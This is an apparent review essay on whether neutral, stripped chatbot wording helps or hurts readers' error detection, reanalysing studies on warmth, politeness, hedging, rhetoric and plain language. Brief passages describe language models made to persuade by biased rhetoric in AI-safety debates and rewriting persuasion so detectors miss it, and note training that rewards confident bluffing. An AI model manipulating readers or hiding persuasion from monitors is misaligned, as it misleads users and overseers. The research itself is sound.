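Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested warmth on both right and wrong answers and recorded what people decided. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals first showed that they recognize themselves in a mirror. A GPT-4.1 chatbot suggested an answer to each, and half its suggestions were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, search the web or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

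About half the participants saw neutral answers, and the others saw those answers rewritten by a warm chatbot. The warm versions opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and closed with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. The rewriting added style instead of stripping it, and was supposed to keep the facts and sources the same.

When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with it significantly more often if it was warm. They also seemed to agree more often with the warm chatbot when it was right, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Yazan and colleagues emphasize the result for wrong answers and conclude that warmth makes people rely on chatbots too much.

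Their estimates fit at least as well with warmth making people readier to agree in general, whether an answer is right or wrong. Warmth multiplied the odds of agreeing by about 2.05 for wrong answers and 1.93 for right ones. Someone with a 50% chance of agreeing with a neutral answer would have a 67% chance of agreeing with the warm version if it was wrong, and 66% if it was right. One effect was statistically significant and the other wasn't, but the difference between them is far too small to mean anything. Warmth seems to have made people more inclined to agree (response bias) while leaving them about as able to tell right answers from wrong ones (discrimination). People who trusted chatbots more in general also agreed more with both right and wrong answers.

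A shift like this does more harm when a chatbot is often wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and a user accepts half of each. If warmth had the effects above, the user would accept about 14 more right answers and about two more wrong ones. This would help the user overall unless accepting a wrong answer was more than about eight times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

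The evidence that warmth has any effect is also fairly weak. Yazan and colleagues included warmth in nine statistical models, and it was significant in only one. It had no significant effect on how many questions people answered correctly, partly because people who rejected a wrong suggestion still had to find the right answer among the other three. The models also adjusted for trust in chatbots, measured at the end of the experiment. If warmth raised that trust, the adjustment may have hidden part of its effect. The difference in tone was also small. Participants rated the neutral chatbot's warmth 4.78 out of 7 and the warm one's 5.66, so a thoroughly stripped answer might have had a larger effect.

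Few people seemed aware of the warmth. When Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven mentioned its warmth, and four of those saw it as a reason to trust the chatbot less. The warmth also didn't significantly change whether people checked the chatbot's answers. That depended mostly on the person, as 82 participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 visited none.

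Checking didn't reliably help either. People who consulted more AI sources were more accurate, but people who visited more ordinary websites were not. The researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict or almost fit, so the result may not hold for questions with an easily found answer. Still, it suggests that readers can't always make up for lost cues by looking things up.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model to be warm can also make its answers less accurate. Their warmer chatbots were 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *OII researcher Franziska Sofia Hafner explains why friendly chatbots make more mistakes*. Users of such a chatbot would see more wrong answers and might accept them more readily.

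### The experiment in which polite wording helped

The main evidence against neutral wording comes from *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin. They gave 196 students from a public university and a military academy 30 hard multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics, history and psychology. The 76 students who worked alone got 39% right, while random guessing would average 25%.

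The other 120 students had help from a program that looked like a chatbot but displayed prepared answers. It gave each student 21 true answers and 9 false ones, and every false answer matched one of the wrong options. Sixty-eight students saw neutrally worded answers, while the other 52 saw versions with politeness markers, phrases such as "with respect" meant to spare a reader's feelings. After each question, students learned whether they had chosen correctly.

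Pak and colleagues expected polite wording to make students more cautious. They reasoned that neutral wording can seem slightly rude because it does nothing to protect the reader's self-image. In a recent experiment on other automated systems, less polite wording had made people rely on the system more. In an older flight-simulator experiment, however, unreliable automation that was polite had led to about the same performance and trust as reliable automation that was rude.

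The students who saw polite wording accepted significantly fewer false answers. They also accepted slightly fewer true ones, but that difference wasn't significant. They scored 69% on the quiz, compared with 68% for the other group. A student who copied every answer would have scored 70%, higher than either group.

### Recalculating the scores

Pak and colleagues describe the effect as modest, but it is larger than it looks in their figures. They report how often students accepted true and false answers as shares of all 30 questions: 0.64 and 0.25 with neutral wording, and 0.62 and 0.20 with polite wording. But 70% of the questions came with a true answer and 30% with a false one, so dividing the first number in each pair by 0.70 gives the hit rate H, and dividing the second by 0.30 gives the false-alarm rate F.

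The quiz scores confirm that the published numbers are shares of all questions. Students in the polite group scored 69%. If they had accepted only 62% of the true answers and 20% of the false ones, they could have scored at most 67%, even by finding the right answer every time they rejected a false one.

Pak and colleagues measured discrimination with A′ and response bias with B″, which do not assume that plausibility follows a bell curve:

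A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

B″ = [H(1 − H) − F(1 − F)] / [H(1 − H) + F(1 − F)]

A′ is 0.5 for someone who can't tell true answers from false ones and 1 for someone who always can. B″ runs from −1 to 1, and negative values mean a readiness to accept answers. Putting the unscaled shares into these formulas gives almost exactly the published scores, so Pak and colleagues appear to have calculated them without the division. The recalculated rows below are approximate because they use group averages, and an exact correction would need each student's data.

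| | Neutral wording | Polite wording |
|---|---|---|
| True answers accepted (H) | 91% | 89% |
| False answers accepted (F) | 83% | 67% |
| A′, published | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| A′, recalculated | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| B″, published | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| B″, recalculated | −0.28 | −0.37 |
| d′, recalculated | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| c, recalculated | −1.17 | −0.82 |

The published A′ scores, calculated without the division, make both groups look much better at spotting errors than they were. A student who accepted every answer without reading it would have unscaled shares of 0.70 and 0.30, and therefore an A′ of 0.79, the same as the neutral group's published score.

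The correction also widens the gap between the groups' A′ scores from about 0.01 to 0.08, and the recalculated d′ is nearly twice as high with polite wording as with neutral wording. The significance tests for accepted true and false answers still hold, because dividing every student's number by the same constant doesn't affect them. The corrected A′ scores would have to be tested again to see whether they differ significantly.

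Both groups of students accepted most of what they read. The published bias scores are positive, which would indicate caution, but the corrected scores are negative. The two recalculated measures of bias, c and B″, rank the groups' caution differently because B″ also depends on how well people discriminate. The more natural description is given by c, which puts the polite group closer to neutral, because students in that group accepted fewer answers of both kinds.

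Extra caution can't explain the whole result. If students in the neutral group had kept their d′ of 0.40 but become strict enough to accept only 67% of the false answers, they would have accepted about 80% of the true ones. The polite group accepted 89% of the true answers.

On average, students in the polite group accepted about 1.5 fewer false answers and 0.6 fewer true ones than students in the neutral group. With so many false answers, polite wording is clearly worthwhile if accepting a false answer and rejecting a true one are equally harmful. This would be less clear with a more accurate chatbot. If 5 of 100 answers were false and each group's acceptance rates stayed the same, polite wording would lead a student to accept about 0.8 fewer false answers and reject about 2.7 more true ones. It would then be worthwhile only if accepting a false answer did more than three times as much harm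 as rejecting a true one.

### Why the polite answers may have helped

Pak and colleagues suggest that polite wording made students pay more attention. Students in the polite group rated the quiz as more mentally demanding (4.71 compared with 3.75), but the other four workload ratings, including effort, did not differ significantly. The polite group may also have found the quiz more demanding because they caught more of the chatbot's errors, and a student who rejects the chatbot's answer has to work out the right one alone.

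If students were used to a flat, machine-like tone, they may also have read the polite answers more closely because the politeness was unexpected. Pak and colleagues doubt this because each answer contained only two politeness markers. If novelty was the cause, the advantage should shrink as students get used to the wording, perhaps even within the 30 questions.

The answers themselves suggest a less flattering explanation. One question was who designed Hearst Castle, a mansion in California. The correct answer is the architect Julia Morgan. The neutral false answer credits an invented Italian immigrant, Giancarlo Fabbroni, and says that he worked on the mansion on nights and weekends, died penniless before it was finished, and left a few drawings that recently sold for millions. This answer isn't neutral in the sense used here, because it tells a colorful story whose details add no real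 evidence. A reader may well find it more convincing than a plain statement that Fabbroni designed the castle.

The polite version repeats most of the same story, but it ends by saying that the new findings about Fabbroni's role warrant "polite further inquiry". A student could take that as a hint to doubt the answer, and the polite version of the true answer has no such hint. If other polite false answers had similar endings, those endings would have helped students tell true answers from false ones, and the politeness itself may have had no effect.

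Rewriting also removed a possible clue. The neutral version says that Fabbroni remained "in Wright's shadow" without having mentioned anyone called Wright, and a careful reader might have noticed that this made no sense. The polite version leaves Wright out, so in this respect it should have been harder to catch.

The polite answers also weren't especially warm. The prompts for this example told the chatbot to add politeness markers but also to make the text less conversational and more like an encyclopedia entry. The polite version of the true answer begins "With respect, Julia Morgan", which is odd because people usually say "with respect" before they disagree with someone. Awkward wording may have slowed students down or made the chatbot seem less competent, although they did not rate its quality or their trust in it significantly lower. The polite answers were also about 8 to 10 words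 longer, but the extra length was more likely to increase students' trust than reduce it (a later section covers length and confidence).

This makes the results easier to reconcile with those of Yazan and colleagues. People tended to agree more with their warm chatbot, which used praise, emojis and enthusiasm, while students agreed less with the polite chatbot, which used stiff, formulaic phrases. A setting that removes enthusiasm could therefore reduce overtrust even if Pak and colleagues' result holds up. But their experiment is evidence against the hope that impersonal wording alone will make people careful. Students who saw the neutral version accepted 83% of the false answers, even though they learned after every question whether they had chosen correctly.

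Both experiments may also have left out some of the cues that critics of stripping want to keep. Yazan and colleagues used mistakes that GPT-4.1 had actually made, but edited the right and wrong answers to have a similar structure. Pak and colleagues asked chatbots for incorrect answers that sounded plausible. A chatbot told to invent a convincing falsehood is unlikely to hedge, whereas the models Sadi and colleagues tested hedged about a quarter of their ordinary mistakes. Students might have caught more errors if the false answers had included such hedges, and a neutral rewrite that deleted them could then have made the students' judgment worse.

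## When readers notice rhetoric and discount it

Persuasive style can also put readers off. In König and Jucks's experiment, heavy praise made a forum post about a drug study seem less credible and its author more manipulative. If readers trust a text less when they notice it is trying to persuade them, stripping out the rhetoric removes a cue that would have made them more cautious.

Persuasive rhetoric, like a hedge, can warn readers of errors only if they notice it and it is more common in false answers than in true ones.

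### Judging an unfamiliar source

In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus lists five ways people decide whether to believe what they read and argues that chatbots frustrate nearly all of them.

| Method | How it works with people | The problem with chatbots, according to Magnus |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Believe sources with a good reputation | A chatbot produces text without any concern for truth |
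| Plausible style | Believe someone who writes about physics like a physicist | A chatbot can write like an expert on anything |
| Plausible content | Reject wild claims and accept modest ones that someone sincerely asserts | Readers can still reject wild claims, but can't tell assertions from guesses |
| Spot checks | Check the claims you know about, then trust the rest | Being right on one topic says little about the next |
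| Sampling | Believe what several sources agree on | Asking several chatbots is little better than asking one |

When persuasive style is stripped out, readers can still reject wild claims, but only those. In a 2023 answer to Magnus, ChatGPT attributed the name of the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis" to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader who knows no philosophy can see that this is wrong, because two of the names don't match. But a spot check could have misled the same reader, because ChatGPT's answers about a closely related, better-known topic were often good.

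The list now seems slightly too pessimistic, because many chatbots search the web and link to what they find, so readers can judge the authority of the linked page instead. Sampling several answers to the same question can also help, because answers that change show that the model is unsure. Liu and Cohan measured confidence this way. Readers can still use both methods when persuasive style is stripped from the output.

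Stripping matters for style because language models break a link that holds among people. People who write like experts tend to be experts, since they usually pick up the language of a subject while learning its content. Magnus adds that a chatbot's confidence or timidity is "set independently of the claims made", which would refute the second premise of the argument against stripping. Magnus argues for this but doesn't measure it, and the claim goes slightly too far, because the models that Sadi and colleagues tested hedged more often when they were wrong.

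### Tidy errors on Wikipedia

*On Trusting Wikipedia* (Magnus, 2009) describes a similar problem in human writing. People who make careless claims often write them carelessly, and the clumsy wording warns readers. But other contributors, who may know nothing about the subject, often fix the grammar and formatting without checking the facts. This can remove what Magnus calls "stylistic flags of implausibility" while leaving the claim unchanged.

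Deleting absurd claims, by contrast, hides how unreliable a source is. Magnus illustrates this with some arithmetic. Suppose a reader judges claims by plausibility, accepting every true claim and rejecting 95% of false ones. If 900 of 1,000 claims are false, the reader accepts 45 of those along with the 100 true ones, so nearly a third of the accepted claims are false. If editors with the same sense of plausibility have already deleted the other 855 claims, the reader believes the same 145 but never sees the absurd ones that would have shown how bad the source was.

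Magnus acknowledges that deleting absurd claims at least protects people who would have believed them. Changing only the wording leaves every false claim in place. It protects readers whom the original wording would have swayed, but it also removes a warning sign that other readers would have noticed.

### Why people might discount rhetoric

Marketing research offers one explanation of how such warnings work. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argue that people learn what persuaders want, which tactics they use and how to cope with them. Consumers then use a sales pitch to refine their opinions of both the product and the seller. A shopper who recognizes "only two left!" as a sales tactic may ignore it or think less of the shop. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe this knowledge as literacy in common marketing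 tactics combined with assumptions about what marketers hope to gain from them.

Readers may not discount a chatbot's rhetoric if they don't recognize it as a tactic. A chatbot that explains knuckle cracking isn't selling anything, so they have little reason to see "Great question!" as one. The phrase may well be there because raters liked it during training, but most users don't think about that. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, hardly anyone mentioned the chatbot's warmth as a reason to trust it less.

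In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) make the broader claim that people have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, which run alongside understanding. They compare this to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust each other not to collide, but they also watch everyone's path, usually without being aware of it, and pay closer attention when someone behaves oddly. Readers can likewise be both trusting and vigilant.

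This conflicts with the idea that people believe by default, as in Levine's truth-default theory. Sperber and colleagues ask how people could recognize a reason for suspicion if they weren't already watching for one. They also question an experiment often cited as evidence for belief by default. Participants read statements about words in the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. People who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. But the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When later experiments used statements that would matter if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

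If Sperber and colleagues are right, even faint signs in an answer may make a reader more or less wary, so users could lose more when those signs are stripped than they would if only obvious signs made people suspicious. The same theory implies that people who don't care much about an answer won't put effort into judging its wording.

The theory also distinguishes vigilance toward the source from vigilance toward the content. Readers judge a source by whether it seems competent and well-meaning, and judge content by whether it fits with what they already know and whether the reasons support it. Supporters of neutral prose want readers to rely on the content, which suits people who know enough to evaluate the claim. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar disease often can't evaluate the claim and has to judge the source instead.

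### Confidence as a commitment

Confident wording is a special case because it exposes the speaker to a penalty. *Confidence as an expression of commitment* (Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, 2017) suggests that speakers who sound sure commit themselves to what they say and accept a penalty, such as a loss of reputation, if it turns out to be wrong. This gives listeners a reason to believe them.

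Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that an error damaged witnesses' credibility more if they had been confident about it. In one experiment, described in the magazine The Psychologist, people compared two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, people found the unconfident one more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy until they get evidence of how well a speaker's confidence matches the facts.

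It is sensible to judge a source by how sure it sounded when it was wrong. Suppose two chatbots each get 20% of their answers wrong and each sound sure in two-thirds of them. The well-calibrated one is wrong in 5% of its confident answers and 50% of its hedged ones. The badly calibrated one hedges at random, so it is wrong in 20% of both. A user has one of the two and thinks both equally likely. If the user catches a mistake in a confident answer, the chance that the chatbot is the badly calibrated one rises from 50% to 80%. If the mistake is in a hedged answer, the chance falls to 29%. If the answers have been stripped of style so that they all sound alike, a mistake doesn't help the user tell which chatbot it is, because both are wrong equally often.

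The harm comes mainly from losing the well-calibrated chatbot's hedges. Losing the knowledge of how to interpret hedges does little harm in itself, because a user who sees no hedges doesn't need it.

The prospect of being caught also discourages people from bluffing. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, argues that listeners' vigilance is a large part of what keeps speakers honest. A mistake has no such consequences for a chatbot. Its developer may lose customers, but that affects the chatbot's wording only if the developer changes the training. Training can even encourage bluffing, since the reward models tested by Fein and colleagues tended to penalize hedges on wrong answers.

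A chatbot's confidence is therefore not a commitment in the sense Vullioud and colleagues describe. Users may still learn to distrust it, whether or not the chatbot has anything to lose, but only if they find out about its errors. Participants in the witness experiments were shown the errors, whereas many chatbot errors are never discovered. The students in the experiment by Pak and colleagues accepted most of the false answers even though they were corrected after every question. The witness experiments also don't show that people judge a machine's confidence as they judge a person's.

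### Rhetoric in detective debates

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people discount rhetoric when an opponent can answer it. The study used debates of a kind researchers have proposed for supervising AI. In each debate, one language model argued that the real culprit in a detective story was guilty, and another accused an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people read one debate, without the story, and chose the suspect they thought was guilty. They earned a bonus if they were right.

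In most of the debates, one side's arguments received one of four rhetorical treatments. Each treatment was used on the true side in some debates and the false side in others.

| Treatment | What it added or changed | Shift toward the treated side |
|---|---|---|
| Length | More words and one more supporting reason | 11.1 points |
| Anchoring | Where in the argument earlier facts appeared | 9.2 points |
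| Jargon | Technical or legal-sounding terms | 7.2 points |
| Fallacies | Flawed reasoning, such as false dilemmas | 7.1 points |
| All four together | | 8.6 points |

Only the combined shift was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. That shift probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues kept only treated debates that had swayed at least one of six language models toward the treated side and none away from it. Some of the treatments, such as jargon, were persuasive style, but others, such as a false dilemma or an extra reason, would remain after a neutral rewrite.

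After giving their verdict, people answered questions about which side had seemed biased. The 30% who correctly named the treated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. This suggests that people discount rhetoric when they notice it.

If the readers who noticed the rhetoric did discount it, they seem to have done so just enough to cancel its effect. Both sides received the treatments equally often, so the treated side would have won about half the time if the rhetoric had had no effect. With these readers, it won 48% of the time. Removing the rhetoric would have done as much for them, and it would also have helped the 70% who didn't identify it. On this reading, the experiment supports stripping. But it couldn't show any benefit from treating rhetoric as a warning sign, because the rhetoric was equally common on the true and false sides and so carried no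 information about who was guilty.

A simpler explanation for the gap is that the questions came after the verdict, so people may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. The published figures imply that about 38% of those who rejected the treated side named it as biased, compared with about 25% of those who chose it. A moderate tendency to find fault with the losing side would produce that difference even if nobody had discounted the rhetoric. Liu and colleagues had good reason to ask afterwards, since asking first would have prompted people to look for bias. They could avoid both problems by having a separate group rate how obvious the rhetoric is in each debate, then checking whether obvious rhetoric sways judges less.

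Speaking order seems to have mattered more than rhetoric. People chose correctly 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, and changing the tone would not remove this advantage of speaking first.

### Emotional news and subtle persuasion

Readers may react to loaded wording without discounting it. Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Rewrites the News*, had language models rewrite an article about local emergency managers who doubted they could count on federal help. The four versions were either neutral or highly emotional in tone, and either balanced or one-sided. Forty-five Americans read each version, and another 45 read the original. They rated what they read on seven-point scales before learning that AI had been involved.

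| Version | Seemed biased | Seemed trustworthy | Arguments seemed lopsided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.00 | 5.38 | 5.33 |
| Neutral, balanced | 4.80 | 5.27 | 5.27 |
| Neutral, one-sided | 5.02 | 5.20 | 5.42 |
| Emotional, balanced | 5.36 | 5.44 | 5.53 |
| Emotional, one-sided | 5.16 | 5.42 | 5.38 |

The ratings don't support the abstract's claim that extreme emotion lowered trust. The emotional versions scored slightly higher for trustworthiness than the neutral ones, and none of the differences in trust was significant. The effect on perceived bias was weak (p = 0.046), and no two versions differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Readers of the altered articles, particularly the emotional ones, did report more disgust, anxiety and anger than readers of the original. The rhetoric seems to have affected their emotions without lowering their opinion of the article.

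The neutral, one-sided version is the most relevant to stripping persuasive style. The models were told to leave out opposing views and keep the tone flat, and readers found its arguments barely more lopsided than the original's. But they hardly noticed one-sidedness in the emotional version either, so the flat tone may not be why they missed it. Ratings for both bias and trustworthiness were also above the midpoint in every version, which suggests some people gave high numbers regardless of the question. The experiment used one article and small groups, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

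Tests of automatic detectors show more clearly what happens when persuasion becomes less obvious. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) collected persuasive news passages, diplomats' social media posts and Reddit arguments. Four language models, instructed to keep the meaning, paraphrased these texts, made their persuasion stronger, or made it subtler and harder to detect. The models also wrote new persuasive texts from one-sentence summaries. The researchers then tested how well the same four models could tell persuasive texts from non-persuasive ones, using F1, a score that combines how many persuasive texts a detector catches with how often its flags are correct.

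| English text | Average change in F1 compared with human originals |
|---|---|
| Paraphrased | −0.67% |
| Persuasion made stronger | +5.33% |
| Written from a summary | +9.75% |
| Persuasion made subtler | −20.42% |

The pattern was the same in five other languages. Two people checked 400 of the English texts, and about 98% met the criteria for being persuasive and following the instructions. This suggests that the subtle versions the detectors passed were still persuasive. The 98% covers all four kinds of text together, though, so the subtle ones may have done somewhat worse.

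Rewriting text to make it neutral has a different goal from rewriting it to hide persuasion, but the result could be similar if the neutral rewrite removes the loaded words and keeps a slanted choice of facts. The detectors were models rather than people, and their task was to identify persuasion, not falsehood. Still, the results show that rewording alone can hide persuasion from a system used to detect it.

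### Teaching people what to look for

If few people notice rhetoric, training might help more of them use it as a warning, but stripping it from answers could undo that benefit. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and loaded wording appears in 10 wrong answers and 10 right ones. A trained reader who checks the 20 loaded answers finds 10 errors, while an untrained reader who checks 20 at random finds four on average. After stripping, the untrained reader still finds four on average, but a trained reader who has learned to check only loaded answers finds none because no answers look loaded.

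A better course would teach people that flat wording is no sign of truth, but they would still have to rely on random checks or on the content. Training can also make people more suspicious instead of more skilled, as the fake-news game Bad News mostly seems to have done.

Training in how to examine an argument is still useful after persuasive style is stripped, because neutral prose can still contain a false dilemma or a conclusion that doesn't follow from its reasons. People have plenty of room to improve, since only 11% of the readers who saw a treated detective debate correctly named the kind of rhetoric in it. Among those who explained their verdicts, people who focused on physical evidence picked the real culprit 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues don't know whether telling people to look at the evidence would make them more accurate, because those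 who did so unprompted may have been better detectives already.

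## Plain language: what it does to understanding and to belief

People can examine an argument only if they understand it. Plain language is meant to make a text easier to understand, which removing the rhetoric doesn't do. *Optimizing Readability and Format of Plain Language Summaries for Medical Research Articles* describes plain language as short, clear sentences and everyday words. A clear order also helps. A text can be plain or neutral without being both, as these invented versions of one claim show.

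| | Plain | Hard to read |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive | "Don't waste your money on vitamin C. It won't save you from a single cold." | "The vaunted prophylactic efficacy of ascorbic acid against rhinoviral infection is an egregious fiction." |
| Neutral | "Taking vitamin C every day does not make most people catch fewer colds." | "Routine ascorbic acid supplementation does not reduce the incidence of upper respiratory infection in the general population." |

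Replacing jargon usually makes a text both plainer and more neutral, but making a chatty answer sound like an encyclopedia may make it harder to read. Plain wording can also help misinformation spread, because people are more likely to share it if it is easy to understand and has a clear, simple message, according to George Washington University's *Explaining the Gist of Why Misinformation Is False* (2024). Accurate information written the same way can discourage people from sharing misinformation.

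### Plain summaries and understanding

Some journals publish plain-language summaries of research alongside technical abstracts. Bredbenner and Simon (2019), in *Video abstracts and plain language summaries are more effective than graphical abstracts*, prepared several kinds of summary for two *Nature* papers and randomly assigned each of 538 people to one kind. People given plain-language summaries or videos understood the research better than those given the published abstracts. They also felt that they understood more and enjoyed the summaries more, whether or not they had careers in science.

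Readers do not always learn more from the format they prefer. In three randomized trials by Buljan and colleagues, readers found infographics summarizing a medical review more user-friendly than plain-language summaries, but learned no more from the infographics (cited in Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar, 2025, *A new dimension of simplified science communication*).

Plain-language summaries often differ from abstracts in content as well as wording. In *How to Put It Plainly?*, Kerwer, Stoll and colleagues (2021) studied choices such as how to handle statistical terms and whether to explain the quality of the evidence. A summary that explains evidence quality may give readers information that the abstract lacks, so if they understand more, shorter words may not be the reason. Experiments are also hard to compare because their terminology and methods vary considerably, as Stoll, Kerwer and colleagues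 (2022) note in *Plain language summaries*.

### The easiness effect

Readers who find a text easy may overestimate how well they can judge its claims, which psychologists call the easiness effect. In *The seduction of easiness*, Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012) had laypeople read easy or difficult arguments for scientific claims. The easy arguments persuaded readers more, and made them more confident in their own judgment and less inclined to turn to an expert.

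Scharrer and another team later found the same pattern with real articles about medical research, as Fradera (2017) describes in *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers*. In the study, 73 Germans each read two articles from the popular press and two written for experts, on questions such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. They agreed more with the claims in the popular articles and felt less need to consult an expert. But the popular articles also contained less detail, so plain wording may not have caused the effect. The researchers suggest that simplified accounts make readers feel they have a fairly complete picture, according to Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*.

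A third experiment is more useful for judging whether readers catch errors, because some of its claims were right and others were wrong. In *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021) recruited 43 German students who strongly believed that humans are causing climate change. Each student read two texts that blamed human activity, such as methane emissions, and two that blamed natural causes, such as changes in the sun. One text of each kind was easy, and the other contained many technical terms and abbreviations. The claim itself was always in simple words. Students gave ratings from 1 to 7.

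| Average rating | Human cause, easy text | Human cause, difficult text | Natural cause, easy text | Natural cause, difficult text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before reading | 5.58 | 5.30 | 2.63 | 2.88 |
| Agreement after reading | 5.63 | 4.79 | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| Confidence in own judgment | 4.56 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 3.05 |
| Desire to consult an expert | 3.88 | 4.86 | 4.67 | 4.40 |
| Credibility of the author | 5.40 | 3.95 | 3.26 | 3.02 |

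Scharrer and colleagues conclude that easy wording affected students only when a claim fitted their beliefs. The ratings for confidence, experts and credibility support this, but the agreement ratings don't. Agreement already differed a little before the students read anything, so the changes are more informative than the final scores. For human causes, agreement rose by 0.05 after an easy text and fell by 0.51 after a difficult one, a gap of 0.56. For natural causes, it rose by 0.53 after an easy text and by 0.07 after a difficult one, a gap of 0.46. The difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant.

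Humans are the main cause of current climate change, so easy wording seems to have increased students' agreement with correct and incorrect claims by about the same amount. Like warmth in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, it appears to have changed response bias rather than discrimination between correct and incorrect claims. This evidence is only suggestive because the study had 43 students and two claims of each kind.

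Salzmann and colleagues looked for the easiness effect in animated videos about psychology research. They had 179 students from other fields watch four videos, with narration taken either from the technical abstracts or from the plain-language summaries. Students rated the plain versions 5.16 for trustworthiness on a seven-point scale, and the technical ones 4.56. Their confidence that they could evaluate the research was 3.52 with the plain versions and 3.11 with the technical ones. Their readiness to make a decision without further information did not differ significantly between the two versions.

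These results don't show that the plain videos made students overconfident. Average confidence was below the middle of the scale even with the plain versions. All the videos described real published studies, so students who trusted the plain ones more may have been right to do so.

The largest of these experiments casts doubt on the easiness effect. Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025), in *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, had 1,192 people read a text with varying amounts of jargon. Avoiding jargon did not cause overconfidence or the other harmful effects that earlier work had led them to expect, but it made the author seem more honest and well-meaning. Salzmann and colleagues also mention a 2023 experiment by Jonas and colleagues in which scientific features of a text made it more credible but easy language did not. Such features include references and details of methods,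 which are also common in encyclopedic prose.

Plain wording often makes readers trust a text more, but the evidence that it makes them overrate their own judgment is weaker. Most of that evidence comes from small experiments, and the largest one did not find the effect.

Where the easiness effect occurs, warnings don't seem to remove it. Scharrer and colleagues, in *Watch Out*, gave 41 people easy or difficult texts that made fictitious health claims, some labeled as disputed by fact-checkers. The labels made readers more skeptical, but the easy texts were still more persuasive than the difficult ones. Salzmann and colleagues showed some of their students a 4.5-minute video explaining the easiness effect before the other videos, but it made no significant difference to any of the ratings.

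### Why easy statements seem true

One explanation for the easiness effect is that readers mistake a simple account for a simple subject. Another is fluency, or how easily people read and process a text. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested whether fluency affects belief by showing 229 students statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, some in easily visible colors and others in paler ones. Students judged the paler statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the more visible ones significantly more often.

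The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. Repeating a statement, which also makes it easier to process, has a larger effect. Dechêne and colleagues estimated that effect at 0.49 in a 2010 meta-analysis of 70 studies.

People can learn to treat fluency as a sign of falsehood instead of truth. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) trained participants to do this in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, and participants learned this more easily when the fluency came from color than when it came from repetition. Chatbot users rarely get such training, and it would help them only if the chatbot's wrong answers were easier to read than its right ones.

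### Whether harder text makes people think harder

If easy reading makes people less careful, harder reading might make them more careful. The best-known evidence is a 2007 experiment by Alter and colleagues, which used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems with tempting wrong answers. For example, if five machines make five toys in five minutes, how long do 100 machines need to make 100 toys? Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is five. Participants solved more of these problems when the font was hard to read.

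*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of an experiment on hard-to-read fonts with those of 16 attempts to repeat it. The fonts slowed people down slightly but did not help them solve more problems. Meyer and colleagues also looked for a benefit among people of different ability and in different settings, and found none. The original experiment had only 40 participants, while the data researchers later assembled covered more than 7,000, according to The Learning Scientists' *The Elusive Effect of Font Disfluency on Problem Solving* (2016).

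Later studies also found no benefit from hard-to-read fonts. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, found that the fonts did not improve problem solving, regardless of how good people were with numbers. Taylor, Sanson and colleagues, in *Disfluent Difficulties Are Not Desirable Difficulties*, found that one such font, Sans Forgetica, did not improve memory.

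These experiments tested hard fonts rather than hard wording, so they can't rule out that technical language makes readers more careful. But the climate experiment shows little sign of that. When students explained their judgments of the difficult texts, more than a third mentioned how hard or easy the text was to understand. Some of them may have marked a claim down because they couldn't follow the argument, not because they found a fault in it. So there is little reason to make neutral prose difficult on purpose.

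### How jargon hides a bad explanation

Jargon can make even accurate information less persuasive. In *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019) tested this with 650 people who read about new technologies. Jargon made the information harder to process, and readers then resisted it more, saw the technologies as riskier and supported them less.

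Jargon, however, can make bad explanations seem better. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 people. In the first three, people rated how satisfying they found scientific explanations, for example of why some candy gives off light when crushed. Some explanations were circular, saying little more than that crushing the candy can produce light. Others described every step from cause to effect, and the rest fell in between. Cruz and Lombrozo either added jargon to an explanation or replaced some of its everyday words with jargon.

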